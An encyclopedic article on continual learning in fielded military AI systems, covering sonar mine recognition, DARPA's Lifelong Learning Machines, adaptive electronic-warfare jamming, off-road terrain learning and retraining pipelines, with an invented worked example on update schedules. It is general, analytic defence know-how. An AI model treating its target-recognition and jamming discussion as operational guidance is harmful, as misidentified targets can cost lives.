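# Continual learning in fielded military AI systems

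## What it means for a fielded military system to keep learning

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn from a sequence of changing data or tasks while keeping their earlier abilities. Many researchers also call it "lifelong learning". With most military AI systems, by contrast, engineers train a model, a test team checks it, and the version that units receive does not change until engineers send out another. Striveworks (2026), a Texas company that sells retraining software to the US armed forces, cites government reports that many AI systems get one round of training and few updates, so their performance decays. The company has a commercial interest in stressing this, but engineers have also described the decay in some detail in mine hunting.

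A navy looking for mines can send an autonomous underwater vehicle over the seabed with a side-scan sonar, which sends sound out to both sides and builds a picture from the echoes. A mine appears as a bright shape with a shadow behind it, and software called an automatic target recogniser flags such shapes. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the performance of these recognisers falls rapidly once the vehicle leaves easy terrain. Strongly textured seabeds produce false alarms and hide real objects, while marine growth and scouring currents change how the objects look. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, describes the same weakness and attributes it to recognisers made for uniform seabeds with little marine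 life. In a remark published by the software firm Latent AI, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, said that the bottom of the Red Sea does not look like the bottom off Hawaii.

Such a recogniser tells a mine from a rock by a rule it acquired in training, not one a programmer wrote. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes machine learning as a process that lets a model learn its own procedure from a large number of examples, with correction when its output is wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, and a single one usually has no plain meaning, so an engineer cannot fix how the model recognises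 rocks by finding and editing the weight responsible.

A network's weights change during training but not during ordinary use. At sea, the network scores every sonar picture with the same fixed weights. If it wrongly flags a boulder today, it will flag the same picture tomorrow, however many times an operator has dismissed it in between. Engineers call a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives distribution shift. This happens when the network is used on a seabed that its training data left out, even though the software is working as it was trained to.

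### What counts as continual learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper on language-model agents, describes a system after its nth step by its weights, θₙ, and its state, sₙ, which includes any context or memory that carries experience forward. A system learns continually when experience changes θ or s, the change lasts and improves later work, and the system keeps its useful earlier abilities.

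A fixed model can react to new inputs, sometimes in elaborate ways, without learning from them. Guerneve and colleagues at SeeByte, an Edinburgh company, built software that inserts simulated objects into the sonar picture, runs the recogniser on the result and counts how many it finds. This gives a map of the places where the recogniser does badly. In a simulated mission, the vehicle's planning software used such a map to pick out those places so that the vehicle could return at the end and collect more data. The route adapts to the seabed, but the recogniser's parameters θ do not change, so after ten such missions it would be no better on marine growth than it was at the start.

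A model can also use information that someone supplies during one task. An analyst might give a language model a description of local vehicle types and get better answers for the rest of the session. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model holds the description in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once, and its weights do not change (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ). The description is lost when the session ends. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), extra computation on one question may improve that answer, but it becomes continual learning only if the system stores something that influences later behaviour. By that standard, a system that saves the analyst's description, retrieves it the next week and does better work because of it has learned something, although its weights are the same.

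*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that continual learning should make a system more competent as the world changes, but that researchers have come to treat it as a matter of managing context and preventing forgetting. In its experiments, methods that compress context improved efficiency but did little for the ability to learn new tasks. This matters when judging a military product, because a growing store of notes is easy to demonstrate and may improve nothing. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark built from abstract puzzles, tests whether a system still has a skill from one task when a similar task comes up, and whether the experience also helps on related tasks it has never met. The benchmark treats prompts, memories and weight changes alike, so it is fair to ask any vendor whether its system can do the same.

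An ordinary software update changes a system's behaviour, but the system's own experience does not cause the change. Engineers may repair a display fault, move a model to a new chip or swap in a recogniser that they trained on purchased images. Scheduled retraining also reaches the unit as a new version, but the change comes from field data. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry for a commercial product, *Arize Ai*, describes the steps that the US Navy's Project AMMO needed for its target-recognition models: monitor the model after deployment, get data off the platform, retrain quickly, compile the result for the hardware, then validate and redeploy. If the new version can still do what the old one could, the system made up of the vehicles, the data link and the training centre has learned, although no single vehicle has.

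The line between continual learning and good product development is not sharp. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes a US Army research centre that worked with an operational unit in 2026 and used soldiers' feedback to refine a target-recognition tool for drones. This counts as continual learning if the unit's experience went into the tool's training and someone checked that the tool could still recognise its earlier targets.

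### What changes, where and when

The most direct way for a system to keep learning is to change some or all of its network's weights. Retraining all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation and, as Hou and colleagues note, is prone to interference between old and new tasks, so many methods freeze the main network and train a small add-on module beside it. Another option is to leave the weights alone and add to a store of skills. Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, describe a robot controller of this kind, which most of them developed at the company Skylark Labs. When the robot succeeds at a slight variation on a known skill, such as a familiar grasp with the object farther away, the software stores that success as a new entry it can retrieve later, while the networks remain as they were when they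 left the laboratory.

Controller parameters are a simpler case. A controller is software that turns a measured error, such as a drone tilting two degrees too far, into a motor command, and its few parameters set how strongly it responds. A drone that picks up a heavier load may need different values. Engineers can often say what each parameter does and what range is safe, which they can rarely do for a neural network's weights.

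Hou and colleagues discuss these options under the heading "where", meaning which part of the system holds the ability. Where the computation physically happens is a separate question, and a pressing one for a military system. A central facility has computing power and people to label data and test the result, while a vehicle has only what it carries. Singh and colleagues list the conditions a vehicle faces in the field: an absent or intermittent link, only occasional human guidance, and a control loop that cannot wait while the system stores what it has learned.

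Some designs fall between the two. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020) proposed retraining a sonar recogniser during the mission, with methods light enough for the vehicle's own computer. A human operator still had to supply the correct answers, at roughly ten seconds per picture. Guerneve and colleagues later contrasted this approach, which needs regular operator input, with their own terrain-mapping software, which they meant for vehicles with little or no communication.

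The timing of a system's learning determines who can inspect a change before it takes effect. If the system learns between versions, a test team can examine each one. If it learns between missions, there is less time, perhaps a night in harbour, but somebody could still inspect the system or refuse the change. If it learns during a mission, it acts on the change at once, and nobody has tested the exact version now running.

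| Case | What changes | Where | When | Continual learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-survey of difficult seabed, Guerneve and colleagues | The route only | On board | During a mission | No |
| Language model with a briefing in its context | Temporary context | Wherever the model runs | During one task | No, unless the system keeps and reuses it |
| Project AMMO retraining chain, Defense Innovation Unit | Weights | Central facility | Between versions | Yes, if earlier abilities survive |
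| Sonar retraining with operator labels, de Bodinat and colleagues | Weights | On board by design, tried only in simulation | During a mission | Yes, if earlier abilities survive |
| Stored robot skills, Singh and colleagues | Skill library | On board | During a mission | Yes, within skill families it already has |

### Forgetting, and the pull between stability and plasticity

Keeping earlier abilities is the hard condition to meet, because a network uses the same weights for sand and rock. Training on rocky pictures changes those weights to reduce errors on rock. If the batch contains no sandy pictures, the training process can't detect that the answers on sand are getting worse. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues define the ideal formally as keeping the expected error summed over tasks 1 to k low after the kth task, even though the data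 from tasks 1 to k−1 are no longer fully available.

In a sonar experiment, de Bodinat and colleagues generated 160 kinds of simulated scene, with different seabeds and noise levels, and trained a recogniser on 49 easy ones. During each test mission they retrained it every ten pictures. They scored it by mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding the real objects and penalises false detections. On missions over a single kind of seabed, retraining on only the ten latest pictures raised the score by 2.2 points, from 81.3. When the seabed changed during the mission, the same procedure lowered the score by 4 points, from 80.5. Mixing in randomly chosen pictures from the original training set raised it by 3.6 points instead. The scores come from the mission's own pictures, not from a return to the original seabeds, so they do not measure forgetting directly. They do show a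 recogniser fitting itself to the last stretch of seabed and doing worse on the next as a result.

Researchers describe the underlying conflict as one between stability, or keeping what the system has learned, and plasticity, its remaining ability to learn something new. A fixed model is perfectly stable but cannot learn, while one that adjusts freely to each new image loses what it learned before. Every continual learner falls somewhere between these extremes, and choosing the right balance is part of the technical work of updating a network.

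A system can also lose abilities that nobody thought to measure. Hou and colleagues cite a language-model benchmark in which training on a series of new tasks weakened the models' general ability, instruction following and safety behaviour. Similarly, a mine recogniser might start raising false alarms on fishing gear after an update that everyone judged by its success on a new type of mine.

### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme

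Military interest in the problem became an organised effort in 2017, when DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) on 16 March (DARPA, 2017). The formal call for proposals was dated 12 April, according to *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program* (Mishory, 2017). The programme responded to a complaint, summarised in *DARPA Broad Agency Announcement* (Wright, 2017), that AI systems used only what people had programmed or trained into them in advance and could not learn from the data they encountered while running.

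DARPA's programme page, *L2M*, describes the aim as systems that "learn continuously during execution and become increasingly expert while performing tasks". They were to learn within safety limits, apply old skills to new situations and retain earlier learning. The page also gives a military reason, which is that defence situations can be unpredictable and a system has to adapt quickly.

In July 2018 the programme's manager, Hava Siegelmann, in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, a set of slides, listed five core capabilities:

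1. Continual learning: the system learns during execution, from data that do not arrive as independent samples from one unchanging source.
2. Adaptation to new tasks and circumstances: it applies earlier skills to novel situations without forgetting earlier tasks.
3. Goal-driven perception: it selects and interprets its input signals according to the mission.
4. Selective plasticity: it balances stability against plasticity, which includes knowing when to learn.
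5. Safety and monitoring: its behaviour stays correct while the system continues to change.

The list uses "continual learning" more narrowly than most researchers now do, because it puts the preservation of old skills under adaptation instead. Siegelmann's examples were a car that gets better at driving on snow each time it does so and a plane that learns to fly more efficiently and safely. She also used terms from computing theory to explain that an ordinary machine changes its output according to its input, whereas the machines she wanted would change their program.

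L2M was basic research. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) named teams that were studying how the brain's hippocampus and cortex divide the work of memory and how salamanders regenerate, hoping to turn the biology into algorithms. By March 2019 the programme supported 30 groups. That month, DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) described a physical robotic limb, a laboratory device at the University of Southern California, that learned a walking task after five minutes of random movement.

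The programme produced five complete systems, all of which ran in simulators. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about how to measure such systems, lists an indoor search robot, a drone, a road vehicle, an explorer of open terrain and a player of the strategy game StarCraft 2. None of the five was a fielded military system. The paper dates the start of the programme to 2018, and DARPA now marks the programme as complete.

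In the Army's 2026 drone work, engineers were still adapting the tool themselves, although Siegelmann had predicted in the 2019 announcement that fixed methods would "quickly give way" to systems that learn in the field.

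## Choosing between a fixed model, scheduled retraining and learning on board

A team building a military AI system has to decide early whether the system should learn after it is fielded, because the decision determines what data the system must record, what computer it carries and how testers will check it. The team can keep the model fixed, retrain it on a schedule at a central facility, or use on-board learning, in which the fielded system changes its own weights or stored skills.

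In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) describe three ways for a system to keep performing when conditions change, using a driverless vehicle as the example. An invariant vehicle drives the same way whatever the road is like. A responsive one slows down when dust covers the road, but carries nothing over to the next trip. An adaptive one learns how dust affects its braking and drives differently afterwards. Other things being equal, they favour the invariant system because it needs no time to adapt, although responsive and adaptive systems can cope with a wider range of changes. A fixed model can be invariant or responsive, so it is a reasonable default unless the team has a reason to choose otherwise.

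### Five criteria

How fast conditions change matters only relative to how fast updates can arrive. Marine growth alters a seabed over weeks or months, so monthly retraining can probably keep up. But during a flight, an enemy radar can switch to a mode that nobody has recorded. The RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) concludes that US Air Force systems must reprogram themselves within seconds to minutes to deal with the most advanced threats.

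To learn on board, a system also needs a way to find out whether its predictions were right. A ground vehicle that predicts smooth terrain can check this almost at once by measuring how much it shakes, without any human input. A drone that labels a vehicle as a tank usually gets no confirmation of what the vehicle was. If it trained on its own labels, it would treat its mistakes as correct answers and become more confident in them.

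Losing the link to a central facility is often not enough reason to learn on board, because the unit can wait for the link to return. Andreas Hellander runs Scaleout, a company that sells software for training models across scattered devices. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, he describes a disconnected device that keeps running its last approved model and stores its detections until it reconnects. On-board learning becomes attractive when the unit can't reach the facility and conditions are changing too fast for it to wait.

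The more harm one wrong output can do, the less trial and error the team can accept. The team can tolerate a rough ride while a driving system learns, but no amount of learning justifies a strike on the wrong vehicle.

Lastly, the team should ask whether it can undo a change. Engineers can return a system to an earlier approved version, a step called rollback, if they kept a copy and somebody noticed the fault. Rollback restores the software but does not undo what the system did in the meantime, and some of those effects may be irreversible.

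These criteria should not be combined into a single score, because one can rule out an option regardless of the others. Missing feedback, for example, rules out unsupervised on-board learning even if conditions change by the minute, because rapid change alone does not show that a system can learn safely.

### A worked example: how often to update

The following invented figures show why the fastest schedule isn't always the best. Suppose a recogniser loses d percentage points of accuracy a week as conditions change, and engineers update it every T weeks. Each update brings the model fully up to date. Just before the next update, its accuracy is down dT points, so its average shortfall over the interval is dT/2 points.

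Updates can also do damage. Engineers call a loss of performance that an update introduces a regression. Suppose that each update has a probability q of carrying a regression that the tests miss, and that this costs c points until the next update. The expected cost is qc, which gives

average loss = dT/2 + qc.

Let d be 1 point a week and c be 30 points. A shorter interval T leaves less time for testing, so q rises.

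| Update interval (T) | Chance of a missed regression (q) | Loss from ageing (dT/2) | Loss from regressions (qc) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 0.01 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 13.3 points |
| 4 weeks | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 points |
| 1 day | 0.3 | 0.07 | 9.0 | about 9.1 points |

Daily updates almost eliminate the loss from ageing, but they are still worse than four-weekly ones because so many bad updates get through. If the team could test daily updates as well as it tests four-weekly ones, keeping q at 0.05, the average loss would be about 1.6 points. With these numbers, daily updates do better than four-weekly ones when q is below about 0.11.

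The best schedule also depends on d. With the three values of q in the table, the half-yearly schedule has the lowest average loss when the model ages by less than about 0.11 points a week, four-weekly updates have the lowest between there and about 3.9 points a week, and daily updates have the lowest above that. So a team that has not measured how quickly its model ages has no basis for choosing an interval. On-board learning during a mission brings T close to zero, and q then depends on the automatic checks the system carries.

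The formula leaves out several important factors. It assumes that each new model is current on the day it arrives, but engineers need time to collect and label data, then train and test the model. If this takes L weeks, the ageing term becomes d(T/2 + L). A three-week delay would raise the loss with four-weekly retraining from 3.5 to 6.5 points, which is a reason to shorten this process before shortening the retraining interval.

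Rollback, by contrast, reduces the expected loss from regressions. If a unit on the four-weekly schedule notices a regression after one week and returns to the previous version, the expected loss falls from 1.5 points to about 0.5, even allowing for the older version being four weeks further out of date. The formula also assumes that the next update removes a regression, which may not happen if both updates use the same faulty data.

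An average also obscures how much performance varies from day to day. On the half-yearly schedule, the recogniser has lost 26 points by the last days before an update. On the daily schedule, the unit has a badly damaged model on about three days in ten and does not know which days. The formula treats all lost points as equal, although missing one type of mine may matter far more than ten false alarms on rocks. It also assumes that the model ages steadily, but an opponent may change equipment overnight and cause the whole loss at once.

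### Unfamiliar radar and radio signals

Electronic warfare is the strongest case for learning during a mission. An aircraft detects a radar signal, compares it with a library of known signals and selects a jamming technique that engineers prepared for that radar. DARPA argues that this method becomes less effective as radars change from fixed analogue designs to programmable digital ones with unknown behaviours.

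Updating the library used to take months or sometimes years, according to Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, quoted in The National Interest. In peacetime, a surveillance aircraft usually recorded the new signal, a laboratory worked out how to jam it, and other aircraft then received the result. In a conflict, she said, an unfamiliar signal would leave an aircraft exposed.

F-35 pilots met a milder version of this problem while patrolling NATO's eastern edge after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Trevithick (2026) reports in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* that the pilots knew from intelligence about an SA-20, a Russian-made air-defence system, but the jet did not identify it. Colonel Craig Andrle, who then led the fighter wing, thought the system's radar might be using a wartime mode that nobody had seen before. The jet still flagged the signal, and personnel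 updated the jet's data and reloaded them. Reprogramming on the ground was good enough in this case, but nobody was firing at the aircraft.

DARPA set up two programmes to move this work into the field: Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) for radars, and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) for wireless communications. AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, an interview with the DARPA manager Paul Tilghman, describes how ARC was meant to work. The software isolates an unknown radar signal from surrounding signals, deduces what threat the radar poses, then composes and transmits a countermeasure. It then checks the radar's behaviour to see whether the jamming worked. DARPA's *BLADE* page describes assessing jamming in the same way, from "over-the-air observable" changes in an enemy radio.

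That last step provides the feedback that learning needs, but the feedback is imperfect. A radar may go quiet because the jamming succeeded or because its crew switched it off. An opponent who knew how the system learned could also fake the reaction.

Lockheed Martin announced BLADE's flight tests in June 2016, in a release that RF Globalnet and Intelligence Community News both carried as *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming*. The company claimed that the system countered threats "in minutes, not months". Engineers flew a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft, for several hours at a government test site. BLADE's targets were test signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. More than 25 people from government organisations watched it sense, characterise and jam radio links that were also adapting.

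This is evidence that the process ran in flight against real transmissions, but it is much weaker evidence of continual learning. The company gave no success rate and did not say whether a countermeasure the system worked out in the first hour was still available and effective in the last.

Public evidence for ARC is thinner. BAE Systems' *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014) projected live flight tests and final implementation by 2018. In a later announcement, *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract*, the company planned further readiness testing and steps towards putting the technology on fifth-generation fighters. Neither announcement reports results. Tilghman expected the technology to be available in five to ten years. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force requested $44.3 million for a new programme in the same field. HigherGov's *Cognitive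 Electromagnetic Warfare* lists the programme under system development and demonstration.

Updating from the ground has become much faster. The US Air Force flew 30 sorties with Angry Kitten, a jamming pod, in an operational assessment. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*, engineers changed the software within hours of seeing how it performed against certain threats, and a test flight the next day confirmed the improvement.

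Lockheed Martin claims something similar for a machine-learning model on the F-35. In a trial called Project Overwatch, the model helped identify emitters, the sources of radar and radio signals. After a flight, engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and reloaded it for the next flight. Trevithick says outsiders don't know how long the full cycle took, including moving the data off the aircraft and the new model back on. This is scheduled retraining on a very short schedule, since the model did not change in flight. Trevithick calls a system that updates itself in flight a "holy grail" of the field.

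Much of the AI now flying in electronic warfare may involve no learning. Breaking Defense (2025) describes Raytheon hardware that runs radar-analysing algorithms inside an existing warning receiver. L3Harris (2026) reports a test in which uncrewed aircraft detected and responded to threat signals, and rerouted others, without human input. A fixed model could do either, so a buyer should ask the vendor what changes remain in the system after the flight.

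Tilghman argued that electronic warfare is a good place for AI to act alone, because the system does not control a lethal weapon and can correct a bad decision almost immediately. That argument is persuasive for jamming a radio link, where the system can try another signal if the first has no effect. It is less persuasive when a missile is already approaching an aircraft, because the system may get only one attempt, although a fixed library with no answer would not protect the aircraft either. The argument does not cover identification, where a wrong label for an emitter could send the aircraft into danger or contribute to a strike if the pilot relies on it. Updating between flights therefore suits identification better, and in Project Overwatch the pilot saw the older system's answer alongside the new one. For jamming, learning in flight is defensible if the software can choose only from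 signals within limits that engineers set in advance.

### Terrain that a vehicle learns by driving

An off-road vehicle has to judge from a distance whether a green patch is short grass, thick brush or a ditch. In *SALON*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024) built software that learns to do this from the vehicle's own motion. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and the team tested the software on a full-size all-terrain vehicle.

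A vision network with fixed weights, trained in advance by other researchers, turns camera images into numerical descriptions of the ground. When a wheel passes over a patch, the software stores the patch's description with the vehicle's speed and the roughness calculated from acceleration and suspension movement. It then predicts the roughness of the ground ahead by comparing that ground with the stored samples. The software also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the operator sets how cautiously the vehicle treats uncertain ground. The vehicle raises its speed limit step by step while the ride stays smoother than expected. In one example, the vehicle had never driven on grass and overestimated its roughness, but within ten seconds of further driving it could distinguish smooth vegetation from rough.

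The team compared SALON with four fixed methods over five laps of a figure-of-eight course, counting how often a safety driver had to step in to prevent damage. SALON needed three interventions at one roughness setting and four at another. The best fixed model, Velociraptor, needed four, and the other three methods needed between 19 and 23. SALON made two poor route choices at either setting and Velociraptor made eight, but SALON drove more slowly. SALON learned from seconds of experience, while methods that performed comparably had trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

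With one vehicle on one course, the difference between three interventions and four means little. Their timing is more informative. At both settings, two of SALON's interventions came on the first lap, when it had the least experience. A vehicle that learns on board may need the most help just after it reaches new ground, and a fielded vehicle has no safety driver to provide it.

Driving also gives the vehicle feedback only about ground it can drive on, not about obstacles such as trees. A person therefore marked one tree in advance, and the software permanently linked similar features with high roughness. The vehicle also avoids anything that looks unlike every kind of terrain it knows. The roughness measure depended on human judgment too. During earlier drives, a passenger periodically scored the terrain's traversability from 0 to 1, and the team tuned the measure to match those scores.

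*Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian method that changes network weights instead. The team trained a small add-on network on one terrain after another, using data from a four-legged robot and a wheeled one. They scored its terrain maps from 0 to 100 by their overlap with maps that people had labelled. In a test with the legged robot, the score was 10.1 when the network trained only on new terrain and 37.2 when the software also replayed stored features from earlier terrain. The method is meant for use on board, but the team reports training on a separate graphics processor and gives only prediction times for the robot's own computer, so it is unclear whether the robot could train while driving.

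Learning without human labels can also happen off the vehicle. *TravSUITE* (Triest and Shaban, 2026) trained an off-road system for high-speed driving with no human annotation, and a central facility could use such a method to prepare a fixed model. On-board learning is worth adding where a vehicle will meet ground that its training data did not cover and can slow down while it learns. SALON's on-board learning is also easy to undo, because erasing the stored samples removes what the vehicle learned from them. Adaptive flight control gets similarly quick feedback, but a bad first attempt is riskier in an aircraft.

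### Recognising targets

In target recognition, feedback is poor and errors can cause severe harm. A drone's camera can show that something exploded but may not show whether it was a rocket launcher or a farm vehicle. Reliable answers usually come from people who examine the images later, often with other intelligence.

Ukraine's system relies on that kind of labelling. UNIAN's *Україна першою в світі тренуватиме ШІ для дронів* reports that in March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine had millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Developers use them to train networks that detect ground and air targets in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by September British firms could also use the data. Fedorov described a central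 platform with continually updated data, so developers can respond to new vehicles and camouflage without each drone changing how it identifies targets on its own.

The sonar work of de Bodinat and colleagues shows an exception, at least in simulation. An operator provided the missing feedback by supplying the correct answers during the mission. A false alarm on a rock only wastes time, although a missed mine could kill people. For a system that helps select targets for attack, scheduled retraining is the better choice, and a unit that loses its link should keep the approved model and store the difficult cases.

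### Whether a fixed or a changing model is more dangerous

The case against fixed models is that their test results go out of date even though the software does not change. Passing tests on last year's vehicles does not show that a recogniser will work on this year's. Jensen and colleagues warn that modern machine-learning systems can fail sharply and with little warning after seemingly incidental changes, and can be "confidently wrong" in ways that mislead operators. Their paper deals only with unintended changes, but an opponent can also search for a fixed model's weaknesses for as long as it stays in service.

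The case against changing models is that test results apply only to the version tested. After an update, they describe an earlier version, and after a thousand small updates during a mission, they may describe very little of the system in use. Tate (2020), in *T&E of Cognitive EW*, a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, points out that advanced capabilities don't help if commanders lack the confidence to field them. He expects that some form of certification or acceptance testing will always exist. A learning jammer that nobody can certify will therefore not be fielded.

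Both arguments are that the evidence about a system describes the system in use less and less well over time. Which argument is stronger depends on whether the world or the model is changing faster. A team can measure the first by scoring the current version on fresh field data, and the second by counting the regressions that reach units. These measurements don't capture one advantage of a fixed model. Commanders can restrict it to conditions where it still works, such as a familiar seabed, and its faults stay the same long enough for crews to learn them. That advantage disappears if the unit has to operate in the new conditions, as an aircraft facing an unknown radar does.

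A system can also combine the two. Jensen and colleagues suggest one that behaves the same way under some changes and adapts only when it detects others. An electronic warfare system like this would use its tested library for every radar it recognises and compose a new jamming signal only for one it does not. The test team could then certify the library as it would a fixed model and concentrate on whether the system reliably detects unfamiliar signals and what it may transmit in response.

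## Collecting experience from operations and retraining on it

Scheduled retraining is a cycle of seven steps: record, select, transfer, label, retrain, package and return. Each step adds to L, the delay in the update formula. Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to repair, because nobody can label an image the vehicle didn't save.

### From the sensor to the training set

Haley, Dettmering and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent Machine Learning for Government Applications*, designed a cycle of data collection and retraining for military training simulators, which often have no network connection. In their example, a medic practises handing over a casualty by voice, and the simulator's speech recogniser can handle general English but not the phrases medics use. The simulator saves the recordings until it can connect, and a central computer retrains the recogniser on them. They observe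 that government programmes tend to collect data only after someone has identified a requirement for it. A team that fields a system without a recorder will have no operational data to retrain it on when it becomes outdated.

Storage on a small vehicle is limited, but saving only the pictures in which the model found something discards the ones that would show what it missed. The recorder also has to save the time, the position, the sensor settings and the version of the model that was running. Without the version number, engineers can't tell whether a false alarm came from the current model or from one they have already replaced.

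Most of what a sensor records is of little use for training. Chen, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance*, give the example of cutting the important ten-second events out of a four-hour flight. In their design, reviewers at the central facility make these cuts after the recordings arrive, but a unit with a slow data link has to select footage before sending it. If a camera produces 10 megabits a second, four hours of video come to 18 gigabytes, which would take 40 hours to send at 1 megabit a second. Twenty ten-second clips would take 33 minutes.

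The rule for choosing which clips to retrain on determines what the next model can learn. If crews send only dramatic moments, the training set will contain too little footage of empty water, and the new model may mistake waves for ships. If the software picks clips by how confident the model was, it will leave out the targets that the model did not detect at all.

Data can be slow to reach developers for several reasons. A submerged vehicle can send very little through water, so its sonar images usually stay on board until the crew recovers it. Classified recordings may need a security review before they can move to the network where developers work. A unit that is busy fighting may put off sending anything, so data from the heaviest fighting may arrive last or not at all.

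At the labelling stage, people mark what each picture shows. The sonar operators in de Bodinat and colleagues' design needed about ten seconds per picture, and at that rate 10,000 pictures take about 28 hours of uninterrupted work. Military pictures often need specialists, who have other duties. To save time, many labelling tools show the model's answer for a person to correct. A tired reviewer may accept a wrong answer, which then enters the training set as a human-checked label.

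### From the training set back to the unit

Haley and colleagues list several events that could start a training run: any new item arrives, more than a set number of items arrive, or a fixed period in which new data came in ends. Waiting for a set number of items avoids wasting computing time on a handful of pictures, but it can delay the response to a rare new threat that produces only a handful. The run depends on computing power. If engineers train only on the new data, the model may lose older skills, though there are remedies for this.

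Engineers can also misjudge a retrained model. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second clip holds 300 nearly identical pictures. If the software splits these randomly between the training set and the test set, the model will be trained on near copies of almost every test picture, and its score will be far too high. Keeping all the pictures from each flight in a single set prevents this. Haley and colleagues' design automatically compares each new model with the best earlier one, but the engineer must define "better". An engineer who chooses average accuracy may approve a model that has become worse at the one target that matters.

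Packaging converts the trained network into a form the fielded computer can run. The engineers may have to compile it for a different chip or store its weights with fewer digits, and either can change its outputs slightly. The manual release process that Chen and colleagues describe included a test subset of three images, which can show that the exported model runs but not that it is still accurate. The process also computed a checksum, a short code that lets the receiving team confirm that the file arrived intact.

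Finally, the unit has to install the model. Haley and colleagues compare this with a software update, which can be automatic, scheduled or started by hand. Units may wait for a network connection or for a gap between missions. Until all of them have installed it, crews will be using two versions of the model with different faults.

### The mines that never enter the data

A team can run every step of this cycle well and still draw the wrong conclusions, because it usually learns what an object really was only if its model flagged it. Suppose a sonar survey passes 1,000 objects, of which 100 are mines. The model flags 120 objects, 80 of them mines. A camera vehicle then inspects all 120 flagged objects and no others.

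| | Mines | Harmless objects | Inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | No |

The team's records now hold 80 mines, all of which the recogniser flagged, so measured detection is 80/80, or 100%. The true figure is 80/100, or 80%, because the recogniser also missed 20 mines that never entered the data.

The team has an accurate count of false alarms because it inspected all 40. Retraining will therefore tend to reduce them, but it may also increase the number of missed mines, since a model that is less likely to flag rocks may also be less likely to flag mines that look like rocks. If the retrained model found only 70 mines on the next survey of the same seabed, measured detection would still be 100%, and with fewer false alarms the update would look like a success.

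If the engineers leave the 880 uninspected objects out of the training set, the model learns nothing from the 20 missed mines among them, and if they label all 880 as harmless, they train the model to classify those mines as harmless.

The most direct remedy is to inspect some unflagged objects at random. Suppose the team inspects 88 of the 880, or one in ten. On average it will find two of the missed mines, and multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of 20. But the sample is small. If it contains one mine, the team will estimate detection at 89%, and if it contains four, at 67%. There is about a 12% chance that it contains none, in which case the team will still believe its recogniser finds everything.

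Random inspection also takes a lot of effort. The team inspects 1.5 flagged objects for every mine it finds, but it would have to inspect 44 unflagged objects to find one. It can find more mines for the same effort by concentrating on objects that the recogniser almost flagged, but it then has to correct for this when it estimates the total number of mines. Some inspections should still go to objects with very low scores, because any mine that the recogniser confidently dismissed will be among them. A few should go to patches of seabed where the software registered no object, since the figure of 1,000 includes only objects that the sonar picked up.

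A second sensor can do some of this checking. Suppose a magnetometer, which detects metal, leads the team to 90 of the 100 mines, and the sonar recogniser had flagged 72 of those 90. This gives an estimated detection rate of 80% without any random inspection. The estimate is reliable only if the two sensors' misses are unrelated. A mine with little metal, buried in mud, may escape both, which would make the estimate too high. The magnetometer also adds weight, uses power, and requires the team to inspect every piece of scrap iron it detects.

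The team can also wait for better information before labelling the data. If clearance divers later find a mine in an area that the survey passed as clear, an analyst can go back to the old sonar recording and label it. This catches mistakes that no sensor revealed at the time, but the team has to store whole surveys for months, and the model becomes more out of date in the meantime. The labels are also incomplete, because a ship crossing an area safely does not prove that there was no mine in it.

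Random checking takes much less work for drone video than on the seabed, because an analyst can review a sample of frames in which the model detected nothing. Analysts also miss camouflaged vehicles, so this compares the model with a person's judgment rather than with what was actually there.

### When a model labels its own data

Labelling is slow, so a team may have the current model label new pictures and then train on those labels, a method known as pseudo-labelling or self-training. If the team also tests the current model against those labels, the model will score 100% regardless of its accuracy, because the test compares its output with itself.

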